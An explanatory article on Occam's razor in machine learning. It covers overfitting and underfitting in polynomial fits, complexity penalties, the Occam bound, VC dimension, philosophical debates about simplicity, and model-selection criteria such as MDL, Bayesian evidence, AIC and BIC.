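# Occam's razor in learning: when a preference for simplicity improves prediction and when it causes underfitting

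## What it means for a learner to prefer simplicity

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that accounts for the facts. In machine learning, a learner is a procedure that takes in examples and returns a rule for predicting new cases. Usually many rules fit the examples about equally well, so the learner needs some way to choose among them. It applies a version of Occam's razor when it favours simpler rules. This makes it less likely to mistake coincidences in the examples for patterns, but favouring simplicity too strongly makes it miss real patterns.

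Occam's razor goes back to William of Ockham (about 1287–1347), a Franciscan friar from Surrey who, as *Razor sharp* recounts, used it to take apart much of medieval metaphysics and ended up on trial before the Pope. He wrote that plurality should not be posited without necessity. The more famous sentence about not multiplying entities is John Punch's, from 1639. Learning theorists formalised the idea in the 1980s. Blumer and colleagues defined an "Occam-Algorithm" in 1987 and, in a passage quoted in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), wrote that machine learning often aims "to discover the simplest hypothesis that is consistent with the sample data". The term "parsimony pressure" comes from genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by repeated variation and selection. These programs tend to grow, so practitioners began to penalise them for their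 size. The term can also describe any part of a learning procedure that favours less complex hypotheses.

### Three curves through thirty points

In *Overfitting and Regularization*, his lecture notes for a Princeton course, Adams picked 30 values of x at random between −5 and 5, computed y = 2 cos(x) − 2 tanh(x) for each, and added noise with a variance of 1 to each y. He then fitted polynomials of every degree from 0 (a flat line) to 11, each time choosing the coefficients that gave the smallest average squared error on the 30 points. Each fitted curve is a hypothesis, a rule for predicting y from x. All the polynomials up to a given degree make up a hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses the learner can return.

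Training error is the average squared miss on the points used for fitting. It cannot rise with the degree of the polynomial, because any straight line is also a degree-5 polynomial whose extra coefficients are zero. The best straight line had a training error of 2.78, compared with 1.12 for a gentle degree-5 curve and 0.44 for a wiggly degree-11 curve. When Adams drew 30 new points from the same source, the degree-5 curve had the lowest error, at 0.79, compared with 2.16 for the degree-11 curve and 3.24 for the line.

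The straight line underfits because it cannot follow the bends in the data. The degree-11 curve overfits because part of its shape comes from the noise in those particular thirty points, and new points have different noise. The score of 0.79 is lower than any curve can achieve on average, since the noise variance is 1, so the new points must have been a lucky draw. The test is too small for the difference between degree 5 and degree 4 (which scored 0.99) to be reliable, but it is large enough to show that both predict better than the line.

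The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error. It was 1.72 for the degree-11 curve and 0.46 for the line. A small gap doesn't mean that a hypothesis predicts well. The flat line had a training error of 5.48 and an error of 4.73 on new data, so its gap was negative, yet it predicted worse than anything else Adams tried. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the general point in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the gap measures only the difference between the two errors, not how large they are.

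Overfitting and underfitting can also produce errors of very different sizes. *Underfitting vs. Overfitting*, an example in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, fits polynomials of degree 1, 4 and 15 to 30 noisy points from part of a cosine curve. The average squared errors on held-out points are 0.41, 0.043 and 182 million. The script sorts the points and holds them out in ten consecutive blocks, so the polynomials are sometimes tested past the end of the data they were fitted to. There, a degree-15 polynomial can be wrong by far more than a straight line that fits poorly everywhere. A single block probably accounts for nearly all of the degree-15 error, since the spread across blocks is three times the mean, as it would be in that case.

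### Why a learner needs a bias

Nothing in Adams's thirty training points rules out the wiggly curve, which fits them better than the other two. He makes the general point with functions that output yes or no. Three yes/no inputs can combine in eight ways. If the learner has seen the correct outputs for five of those combinations, the other three outputs can be filled in 2³ = 8 ways, so eight functions match everything the learner has seen. For any unseen combination, four of these functions output yes and four output no. With more inputs, the number of matching functions grows but the split stays even, and fitting the training data more closely can't settle which prediction is right because all of these functions already fit it perfectly.

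An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the same data. Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), covers any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the observed training instances". Mitchell proved that a learner without such a bias can do no better than memorise its training data. No bias, including a preference for simplicity, suits every problem. Adams cites David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, according to which a bias that works well on one set of target functions works badly on the rest.

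A bias toward simplicity can exclude complex hypotheses or rank them below simpler ones. A learner that allows only straight lines can't fit a curve, however much data supports it, whereas one that ranks lines above curves can still choose a curve if the data support it strongly enough. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that exclusion is unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He tested a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty of Σ γ^j·w_j², where w_j is the coefficient on x^j and γ is greater than 1, so that coefficients on higher powers are penalised more heavily. On three problems of differing complexity, over a range of training-set sizes, this polynomial did as well as or better than both a plain degree-2 and a plain degree-15 polynomial.

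These are toy curves with a single input. They show that ranking hypotheses can have the same effect as excluding some of them, but they don't show that exclusion is never useful. Still, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate about language models and linguistics, similarly claims that the hard limits of the hypothesis class shape what large neural networks learn less than the soft constraints inside it do.

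### A price on complexity

Much of this ranking fits one formula. The learner returns the hypothesis h that minimises

training error(h) + λ × complexity(h)

where complexity is a number that some agreed rule assigns to h. The penalty strength λ sets how much training error the learner will accept in order to bring complexity down by one unit. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes and fit alone decides. As λ grows without limit, fit stops counting, and the learner returns the simplest hypothesis it has, whatever the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes the corresponding end point for hypothesis classes: the simplest possible class holds a single hypothesis, and then there is no learning problem left.

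Adams's errors are enough to trace what happens in between. Let complexity be the degree of the polynomial, so that each extra degree costs λ:

| Penalty strength λ | Degree with the lowest total | Training error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.027 | 11 | 0.44 | 2.16 |
| 0.027 to 0.065 | 8 | 0.52 | 1.67 |
| 0.065 to 0.335 | 6 | 0.65 | 1.22 |
| 0.335 to 0.487 | 4 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| 0.487 to 2.70 | 1 | 2.78 | 3.24 |
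| above 2.70 | 0 | 5.48 | 4.73 |

The turning point is the penalty strength, λ, at which error on new data is lowest. Here it is a narrow band just below 0.49. With a slightly stronger penalty, the learner switches from a good curve to a straight line, because curves of degree 2 and 3 barely fit better than the line does. In practice, anyone setting λ cannot see the error on new data shown in the last column, so they estimate it using validation data held back from the fitting.

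Degree 5 predicts the new points best but does not appear in the table. Moving from degree 4 to 5 reduces training error by 0.20, and moving from 5 to 6 reduces it by another 0.47, so any penalty per degree low enough to favor degree 5 over degree 4 also favors degree 6 over degree 5. A cap on the degree could have selected degree 5. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* treats a cap on complexity and a suitably chosen λ as two ways to make the same adjustment. This is right for a measure such as the sum of squared coefficients in a linear fit, but it can fail for one that changes in whole steps, as degree does.

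### Two errors that move in opposite directions

Why should the error fall and then rise? Sterkenburg splits the error on new data into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best hypothesis in the class, which more data cannot remove. The estimation error is whatever the learner adds to that by having to choose on limited data:

error of the chosen hypothesis = error of the best in the class + (error of the chosen − error of the best)

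This decomposition is algebraically trivial, but it is useful because a preference for simplicity moves its two parts in opposite directions. Removing hypotheses from a class can raise the approximation error but never lower it, since the best hypothesis either stays or is removed. It tends to lower the estimation error, because fewer candidates remain that could match the noise by chance and have the lowest training error. Learning theory turns this tendency into a guarantee under certain conditions. A penalty has much the same effect without formally removing any hypotheses. At a given λ, some hypotheses are so complex that no improvement in fit could offset their penalty, so the learner effectively chooses from the rest.

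Adams ran a second exercise that shows both effects. He drew 20 random subsets of 30 from 60 points and fitted a polynomial of each degree to every subset. The 20 straight lines nearly coincided, with a variance of 0.11 around their average, but the mean squared difference between that average and the true curve was 2.25. For degree 5, the variance was 0.26 and the mean squared difference was 0.33. For degree 11, the variance was 688, mostly because the curves swung wildly near the ends of the interval. The subsets overlapped, so the curves would probably have varied more if each had been fitted to new data.

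A high training error does not always come from the pressure towards simplicity. The class may contain a good fit that the training procedure failed to find, and Bottou and Bousquet add a third term for this, the optimisation error. Least squares has an exact solution, so for Adams's polynomials the third term is zero and the line's 2.78 comes entirely from the restriction to lines. Neural networks have no such formula, so engineers train them in many small steps, which can end too soon or fail to make progress. Too much pressure and poor optimisation can both produce a high training error, but the first needs a lower λ and the second needs longer training or a better optimiser. If further training at the same λ keeps lowering the penalised total, at least part of the problem is in the training.

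The distinction is not always clear. Adams points out that a search that tries simple hypotheses first and stops at the first adequate one has a preference for simplicity built into its order. Bottou and Bousquet find that when computing time is the limiting factor, less precise optimisation can improve predictions because the time saved can be used to process more examples.

### What counts as complex

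Degree works as a complexity measure for polynomials and for little else. The main alternatives are:

- Program size: the number of nodes or instructions in a decision tree or a program.
- Parameter count: how many adjustable numbers the hypothesis has.
- Weight norm: how large those numbers are, often taken as the sum of their squares.
- Description length: the bits it takes to write the hypothesis down in an agreed code.
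- Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis. Nobody can compute it in general, but Wilson bounds it from above with the size of a compressed file.
- Capacity: how flexibly a whole class can fit arbitrary data. One version, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

These measures of simplicity can disagree. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but by varying it they can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so the class has infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that description length and parameter count depend on the encoding, so a hypothesis that is short in one code can be long in another. Capacity doesn't depend on the encoding, but it is a property of the whole class, so it can't rank two curves in the same class by simplicity. Capacity can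 also be low for a class of very contorted curves, if there are only a few of them. "Prefer the simpler hypothesis" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure.

People also want simple models for reasons other than avoiding overfitting. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, separate predictive accuracy from ease of interpretation and from economy of resources. Small decision trees have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first, and a model with few variables usually takes less memory to store and less time to run. However, simpler models are not always easier to interpret or use. A formula with a single parameter can trace the outline of an elephant, and that parameter is very hard to interpret. Dubova and colleagues also describe a neural network that predicts the solutions of a standard equation in chemistry,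 which takes fewer resources to use than the slow but less complex simulation it replaces. A hospital may reasonably accept somewhat worse predictions in exchange for a rule its staff can follow, but that choice is not evidence that the simpler rule predicts better.

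## Why limiting complexity limits overfitting, and what the guarantee leaves out

A learner with fewer hypotheses to choose from is less likely to find one that matches the noise by chance. The Occam bound quantifies this protection. It limits how far a hypothesis's error on new data is likely to exceed its training error, and it depends only on the number of examples and the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis down.

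### Deriving the Occam bound

Suppose a yes/no prediction problem has m training examples, all drawn independently from the same source as the new cases. The true error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Its training error is the fraction of the m examples it gets wrong.

Start with a single hypothesis that someone chose before looking at the data. Each example is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the fraction of wrongs can be. The probability that the true error exceeds the training error by ε or more is at most

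e^(−2mε²)

The proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) multiplies the total deviation by a positive number t and takes the exponential. Because the examples are independent, the expected value of this exponential is a product of m factors, each at most e^(t²/8). The chance of an average deviation of at least ε is therefore at most e^(mt²/8 − tmε). This bound is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals the expression above. Without independence, the expected value does not split into a product this way, and one can construct dependent examples whose average never settles on the true value.

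Now set this probability equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

But a learner chooses a hypothesis that fits the data after seeing it. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses, and their predictions on ten yes/no examples are independently random. Any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the learner returns that one, its training error of zero is no evidence that it will predict new examples better than chance.

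The union bound deals with this problem. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so δ must be divided among the hypotheses. Any division works if it is fixed before anyone sees the data. The Occam bound bases each hypothesis's share of δ on its code length. Each hypothesis is written as a string of bits, in a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, and a hypothesis with a b-bit codeword gets the share δ × 2^(−b). These shares add up to at most δ. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and record the results as bits, the sequence begins with a particular b-bit codeword with probability 2^(−b). It cannot begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

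The last step is to put δ × 2^(−b) in place of δ in the formula for one hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

Since this holds for all of them at once, it holds for whichever one the learner returns. Wilson points out that the learner doesn't need to use the code during training. Anyone can train a model by any method, then put its training error and compressed file size into a version of this formula.

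A lookup table that memorises m random labels needs about m bits. Its training error is zero, so the bound on its true error is just the margin, √(ln 2 / 2), or 59%. This guarantees nothing better than tossing a coin, which is correct because the labels are random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a hypothesis described in far fewer bits than there are examples is unlikely to encode random labels.

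Blumer and colleagues proved an early result of this kind in *Occam's razor* (1987). They assumed labels without noise and a learner that gets every training example right. The margin then has no square root and shrinks faster, as (b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m, because a hypothesis with true error q fits all m examples with probability (1 − q)^m. Their concern was largely computational. For some classes, finding the shortest hypothesis that fits the data is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method and probably none exists. Blumer and colleagues showed that a learner does not need the shortest one. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) explain in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, the learner's hypothesis may be as long as ℓ^c × m^α, where ℓ is the length of the true rule, c is at least 1 and α is less than 1. If the true rule is 100 bits long, c = 1 and α = ½, then with a million examples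 the learner may return a hypothesis of 100,000 bits, a thousand times longer than the true rule, and its error will still probably be below 7%.

### How the choice changes with more data

Suppose a learner has three candidates, of 20, 400 and 6,000 bits. Their training errors are 12%, 5% and 0%, and for simplicity these stay the same however many examples there are. With δ = 0.05, the Occam bound puts these upper limits on their true errors:

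| Hypothesis | Training error | m = 10,000 | m = 100,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12% | **14.9%** | 12.9% | 12.3% |
| 400 bits | 5% | 16.8% | **8.7%** | 6.2% |
| 6,000 bits | 0% | 45.6% | 14.4% | **4.6%** |

A learner that minimises the bound returns the 20-bit hypothesis with 10,000 examples, the 400-bit one with 100,000 and the 6,000-bit one with a million. It switches from one to the next at about 16,300 and 456,000 examples.

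This is the same trade-off as in the penalty formula, training error plus λ × complexity, except that here the theory determines the size of the penalty. Moving from 20 bits to 400 reduces training error by 7 points regardless of the number of examples. At 10,000 examples the extra bits add 8.9 points to the margin, which outweighs that reduction, but at 100,000 they add only 2.8. The penalty for a given number of bits falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the preference for simplicity weakens as data accumulates.

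### Why minimising the bound can underfit

The numbers in the table are upper limits, and a learner that ranks hypotheses by them is comparing worst cases. Hoeffding's inequality treats every hypothesis as if its errors were as unpredictable as a fair coin. The error count of a hypothesis that is wrong 5% of the time fluctuates much less than that. The same textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives a tighter inequality that takes this into account. In place of 2ε² it has

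p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))

where p̂ is the training error and p is the true error.

With the same data, hypotheses, code and δ, this inequality changes two of the three choices. At 10,000 examples, the limit is 14.0% for the 20-bit hypothesis and 11.9% for the 400-bit one. At 100,000, it is 6.8% for the 400-bit hypothesis and 4.1% for the 6,000-bit one. In both cases the longer hypothesis is now chosen. The looser formula was also true, but most of its slack was in the limits for longer hypotheses with low training errors, so a learner that minimised it would probably have underfitted at both sample sizes.

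Tightening the inequality has limited benefit, because the union bound also assumes the worst case. Suppose the 400-bit hypothesis gets 6% of new cases wrong. No calculation on the 10,000 training examples can establish this, but a test on 2,000 fresh examples can come close. As Sterkenburg notes, the formula for a single fixed hypothesis applies again when the test data are separate. With 2,000 examples, its margin is 2.7 points, so an observed error of 6% guarantees a true error below 8.7%. This is one reason practitioners usually set λ with validation data rather than a bound.

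The bound also doesn't limit approximation error, the error of the best hypothesis in the class. Suppose a learner's only hypothesis is to answer "no" every time, on a problem where 40% of the correct answers are "yes". The hypothesis needs zero bits, so with 10,000 examples its margin is only 1.2 percentage points, even though it predicts very poorly. The 40% training error is a sign of a problem, but it could mean either that the class is too small or that the labels are mostly noise, and a richer class would help only in the first case.

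### Classes with infinitely many members

The code-length argument needs a list of hypotheses, but the straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side can't be listed, because their slopes and positions can take any real value. However, only the number of different ways they can label the data matters. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this by the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way.

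The VC dimension of lines in the plane is 3. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be given two labels in eight ways, and each labelling can be produced by some line. For any four points, at least one labelling can't be produced by any line. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line can put two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other.

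A class has the uniform convergence property if, given enough examples, the training errors of all its hypotheses are probably close to their true errors at the same time. The number of examples needed may depend on the closeness and probability required, but not on the distribution the data come from. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class of yes/no hypotheses has this property exactly when its VC dimension, d, is finite. The margin is then, up to a constant factor, √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m), so d replaces the b × ln 2 in the Occam bound. In 1989, Blumer and colleagues gave a formula for how many examples are enough when the labels have no noise. By this formula, which Keinath-Esmail and Louis reproduce, about 3,850 examples are enough for 95% certainty that every line that classifies them all correctly has a true error of at most 5%.

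The class of all polynomials has infinite VC dimension, so no single margin covers it. Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, gets round this by arranging the class into a sequence of smaller ones, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each smaller class gets a weight w, and the weights add up to at most 1. The learner then returns the hypothesis with the lowest total of

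training error + constant × √( (d − ln w + ln(1/δ)) / m )

where d and w belong to the smallest class that contains the hypothesis. The weights share out δ just as the codewords did. If every class in the sequence holds a single hypothesis, all the values of d are equal and only the weights matter. Choosing weights by code length then gives a close relative of the two-part codes used in description-length methods.

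### Does the guarantee assume that the world is simple?

These derivations don't assume that the true rule is short or smooth. Sterkenburg builds on this fact to give a "means-ends" argument for Occam's razor. The end is accurate prediction with a guarantee. The guarantee is available only if the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension, and it gets stronger as that dimension falls. So anyone who wants the guarantee has a reason to keep the class as simple as their knowledge of the problem allows, whether or not they think the world is simple.

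Sterkenburg acknowledges that the argument is weakened by how often people know too little about a problem to commit to a small class. His second paper, from October 2025, therefore extends the argument to structural risk minimisation, where the overall class can be very rich. He argues that ranking the smaller classes within it helps a lot if the ranking suits the problem and does little harm if it doesn't. His main example has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. If the best hypothesis is in class 25, the margin is about 44% smaller than for a learner that treats the largest class as a whole. If it is only in class 100, the margin is about 2% larger. The margin is smaller for 95 of the 100 classes.

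The philosopher John Norton argued that simplicity in induction only stands in for background facts. On his view, fitting polynomials in order of degree works when the lower degrees correspond to the stronger or more probable processes, so the preference for simplicity is an assumption about the domain. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues found something similar in 2022 when they compared a learner that ranks a simple class above a complex one with a learner that merges the two. Ranking gave the better bound when the truth was simple, and merging did when it was complex.

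Sterkenburg replies that a strategy can be sensible without being a claim about the world. The figures of 44% and 2% support him only on guarantees, because they are changes in a worst-case margin. The actual error can rise by much more than 2%, since a learner that minimises a loose bound may pass over a better hypothesis, as in the example with three candidates. And if the guarantee for the whole class was too weak to be useful, a slightly weaker one isn't useful either.

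For the unlucky case, he relies on a different benefit: the user can detect the problem. Hypotheses from early classes have small margins, so a high training error there is good evidence of a high true error. If the learner chooses from a late class despite the heavy penalty, the ranking probably did not suit the problem. Either way, the user knows to try something else. This helps, but anyone who changes the ranking after seeing the data needs fresh data before the guarantee applies again.

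### Which hypotheses get the short codewords

Because code length depends on the code, any hypothesis can be made short. For example, we can give the 6,000-bit hypothesis from the table the one-bit codeword "0" and put a "1" in front of every other codeword. The new code is still valid. At 10,000 examples, the limit for the formerly 6,000-bit hypothesis drops from 45.6% to 1.4%, while the limit for the 20-bit hypothesis, now 21 bits long, barely changes.

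The guarantee holds only if the code is chosen before seeing the data. If someone names a 6,000-bit rule in advance and it then gets 10,000 examples right, that is good evidence that it will predict well, however complicated it is. If they find the rule by searching through the data and then give it a short codeword, the guarantee does not apply. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, whose textbook Sterkenburg quotes, conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". Kolmogorov complexity limits how much the choice of code matters, but it still matters. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes a rule's complexity by at most the length of a translator between them, but a translator can run to thousands of bits, enough to reverse the order of the three candidates.

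Judea Pearl made a more basic objection in 1978, while proving results of this kind himself. The proofs depend on the number of hypotheses, whether or not those hypotheses are simple. He concluded that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". Pedro Domingos argued similarly in 1999. He accepted that simplicity is desirable in itself, but rejected the claim that the simpler of two hypotheses with equal training error will probably predict better. He wrote that the theorems show only that if someone picks a small set of hypotheses before seeing the data, and one of them happens to fit, it will probably keep fitting, and they don't help in picking the set.

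As an example, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is k^(k^k) for some prime k no larger than the number of examples. Nearly all of these numbers are enormous, so the rules are enormous programs. But with 1,000 examples there are only 168 such primes, and therefore only 168 rules. If one of them fits all 1,000 examples, its true error is below about 0.8% with 95% confidence.

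There is a partial answer to this. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that a class being small is the same as its members having short descriptions, since log₂ of the number of members is enough bits to pick one out. The 168 monsters need only eight bits each once the list is agreed, and the formula k^(k^k) makes the list easy to state. So the guarantee favours hypotheses that are short in a code agreed beforehand. It favours simple hypotheses only if that code gives short codewords to the ones people call simple.

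Daniel Herrmann took this point further in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses and, he argued, learns just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that an infinite list of descriptions has a shortest member but no most complex one. A learner can start with the shortest and allow longer descriptions until one fits, without knowing anything about the target. A learner that starts from some other small set must already have reason to think the set contains the target or something close to it. This is a good practical argument for starting with short descriptions, but it doesn't show that they are more likely to be true, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann on that.

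Counting parameters is an even less reliable guide than code length. The sine curves sin(αx) have infinite VC dimension, although α is their only parameter. For example, if we label the points x = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 by whether the curve is above or below zero there, α = 101π makes them positive, negative and positive. Other values of α give the other seven patterns, and the same method works for any number of further points at 0.0001, 0.00001 and so on, because the digits of α store the labels. Vapnik took such cases as a reason to drop Occam's razor from learning theory. Sterkenburg concludes instead that a class able to fit anything is complex however few parameters it has. Description length supports his conclusion, since a value of α that stores m arbitrary labels takes at least about m bits to write down.

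### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Domingos also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible target function is weighted equally, no learner predicts unseen cases better on average than any other, so no one can prove that simpler hypotheses predict better regardless of the problem.

Learners can still differ in how well they do on the problems people actually have. An average over all possible functions that counts each one equally makes a strong assumption. Ten yes/no inputs have 1,024 combinations, which gives 2^1024 possible functions, and fewer than one in 2^100 of them can be written in under 924 bits. Almost every function in the average is therefore indistinguishable from random noise, which no learner can predict.

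The no-free-lunch theorems are consistent with the Occam bound. On a random function, the bound holds but is useless, because no short hypothesis fits much better than chance and the long ones that do fit have error margins too large to be informative. Sterkenburg distinguishes learners by what they are given. A learner with its hypothesis class built in must fail on some problems, but a general method that takes the class as an input can still have a guarantee, because the guarantee only covers how close the method gets to the best hypothesis in that class.

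Real data are not much like random functions. Goldblum and colleagues make this point in reply to the theorems, arguing that real data sets share a good deal of structure and that a preference for simplicity suits them. Keinath-Esmail and Louis similarly argue that structured data can be compressed, so a learner biased towards compressible functions has an advantage on them. They add that neural networks have this bias and do poorly on the great majority of yes/no functions, which are complex. For them the open question is "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

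This reply has to bring back an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg is right that the guarantee holds without one, but the guarantee only limits the gap between training error and true error. The true error can be low only if some hypothesis near the front of the learner's ranking fits the data well, which depends on the problem.

### Parsimony in scientific models

Dubova and colleagues question how far scientists should follow their long-standing preference for simple models. They separate two meanings of parsimony. A model can be parsimonious because it is inflexible and could fit only a few patterns of data, or because it has few components, such as causes or variables. These often go together but don't have to. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, has many theoretical components but is very inflexible, because its predictions are extremely precise. Learning theory supports parsimony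 only in the sense of inflexibility, so it gives no reason to prefer a model with one cause to a model with three when both allow the same range of outcomes.

Even for prediction, they find that the value of parsimony depends on whether the simplifying assumptions are right. Models with a few important variables seem to predict whether offenders will reoffend about as well as complex ones do. But some simple models used to analyse brain activity detect oscillations that are not there, when the activity is only changing slowly across space and time. Models of genetic covariance restricted to a few dimensions often pick the wrong dimensions. Many psychological models leave out time, place and population, all of which can affect the result. These failures are cases of approximation error, which a guarantee about the gap between training error and true error would not reveal.

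Dubova and colleagues also describe a simulation in which no scientist's model could represent the world correctly. Scientists who chose their experiments at random ended up with better predictions than those who let their current model guide the choice. The simulation concerned wrong models in general, so it counts against parsimony only to the extent that simple models are more often wrong.

Dubova and colleagues suggest that scientists sometimes fit a complex model first and then compress it into a simple one. For example, psychologists used a flexible machine-learning model to find structure in about 40 million moral judgements, then improved simpler theories to match it. In several studies that Dubova and colleagues cite, simple models made by compression were as accurate as the complex originals, while simple models trained directly on the data did worse. If so, the simple class contained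 a good hypothesis, but direct training failed to find it because of the training method or the limited data. Fixing this would not have required a more complex final model.

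## The price of a parameter: description length, Bayesian evidence, AIC and BIC

The Occam bound penalizes complexity without any tuning, but the penalty is often too large because the bound allows for the worst case. Statisticians have derived smaller penalties that also need no tuning. The best-known methods are the two-part description length, the Bayesian evidence, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

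All four methods use likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the observed data. Statisticians call a class of such hypotheses a model, for example all bell curves with a variance of 1 and any mean. Adding a parameter to a model can't lower its best likelihood, just as raising the degree of a polynomial can't raise its training error. Each method therefore penalizes the added parameter and keeps it only if the likelihood rises enough to outweigh the penalty.

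### Description length

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle (MDL) in 1978. In its original form, which *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) summarises, the best theory is the one that minimises

bits to describe the theory + bits to describe the data with the help of the theory

For a classifier, the second part of the code only has to identify the training labels that the classifier gets wrong. If it makes k mistakes on m examples, there are "m choose k" possible sets of mistakes, and the number of bits needed to identify the actual set is the base-2 logarithm of that number. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) treats this as the standard form of MDL for classification.

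The three candidates from the previous section had 20, 400 and 6,000 bits, with training errors of 12%, 5% and 0%. At 10,000 examples, their total lengths are about 5,310, 3,260 and 6,000 bits, so MDL selects the 400-bit hypothesis. The choice moves from the first hypothesis to the second at about 1,600 examples and to the third at about 19,600. Under the Occam bound, the same switches came at 16,300 and 456,000. The list of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of examples, m, while the hypothesis stays the same length, so the penalty per bit, measured per example, falls as 1/m, faster than the 1/√m in the Occam bound.

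Specifying a real-valued parameter exactly would take infinitely many digits, but n observations typically determine it only to within about 1/√n, and digits beyond that precision hardly improve the fit. A range of length 1 contains √n steps of that size, and picking one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. At n = 1,000 that is about 5 bits per parameter.

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes a newer version that gives nearly the same penalty without rounding. It adds up the highest probability the model can give to each data set that could have occurred, and the logarithm of this sum is the model's complexity. A model with one hypothesis has a sum of 1. For two tosses of a coin with adjustable bias, two heads and two tails each get probability 1 and the two mixed sequences each get ¼, so the sum is 2.5. With 1,000 tosses the sum is about 40, which gives a complexity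 of 5.3 bits. For n tosses, the complexity stays within a constant of half the logarithm of n.

### Why a flexible model spreads its probability thin

Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, a distribution over a model's parameters chosen before seeing the data. The evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over that prior:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | w) × p(w | model) dw

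where w stands for the parameters. David MacKay explained how this penalises flexibility with a picture of a tree that has something box-shaped behind it, sticking out on both sides. There could be one box or two boxes of equal height. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, retell the argument: two boxes could produce many other scenes, so each scene gets a lower probability, including the one we see.

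Suppose one model has a fair coin and another has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences, and each model's probabilities for them must sum to 1. The fair-coin model assigns 1/1,024 to every sequence. The flexible model assigns 1/11 to ten heads in a row, which leaves less for balanced sequences. It assigns only 1/2,772 to a particular sequence with five heads, 1/1,320 to one with seven and 1/495 to one with eight. The evidence therefore favours the fair coin when there are three to seven heads, even though some bias always fits the tosses at least as well.

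With more data, the evidence is roughly

best likelihood × (width of the posterior / width of the prior)

The posterior is the distribution over parameters after seeing the data, and the ratio of its width to the prior's is the Occam factor. If the data rule out most of what the prior allowed, the ratio is small and the penalty is large. The posterior for a typical parameter narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so the log evidence loses ½ ln n per parameter, plus an amount that depends on the prior. This matches the MDL penalty because, as Fortuin (2026) points out in *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, the negative log evidence is itself a code length, for a code that sender and receiver build from the prior.

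### AIC and BIC

For a model with k parameters, the two criteria are

AIC: highest log-likelihood − k

BIC: highest log-likelihood − (k/2) × ln n

and the model with the highest score wins. (Software usually multiplies both by −2 and looks for the lowest score.) The price of a parameter is 1 for AIC and half of ln n for BIC, so BIC charges more from n = 8 onwards. At n = 1,000 it charges 3.45.

Gideon Schwarz proposed BIC in 1978. It approximates the log of the evidence by keeping only the terms that grow with the number of observations, n, so the prior drops out. Hirotugu Akaike wanted instead to find the model whose fitted version comes closest to the process that produced the data. Suppose a model with k parameters includes the true process. Fitting moves the parameters from their true values towards values that suit the noise in the n observations, which in large samples raises the log-likelihood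 by k/2 on average. On n new observations, where the noise is different, the log-likelihood is on average k/2 lower at the fitted values than at the true ones. The training log-likelihood is therefore too high by k on average, so AIC subtracts k.

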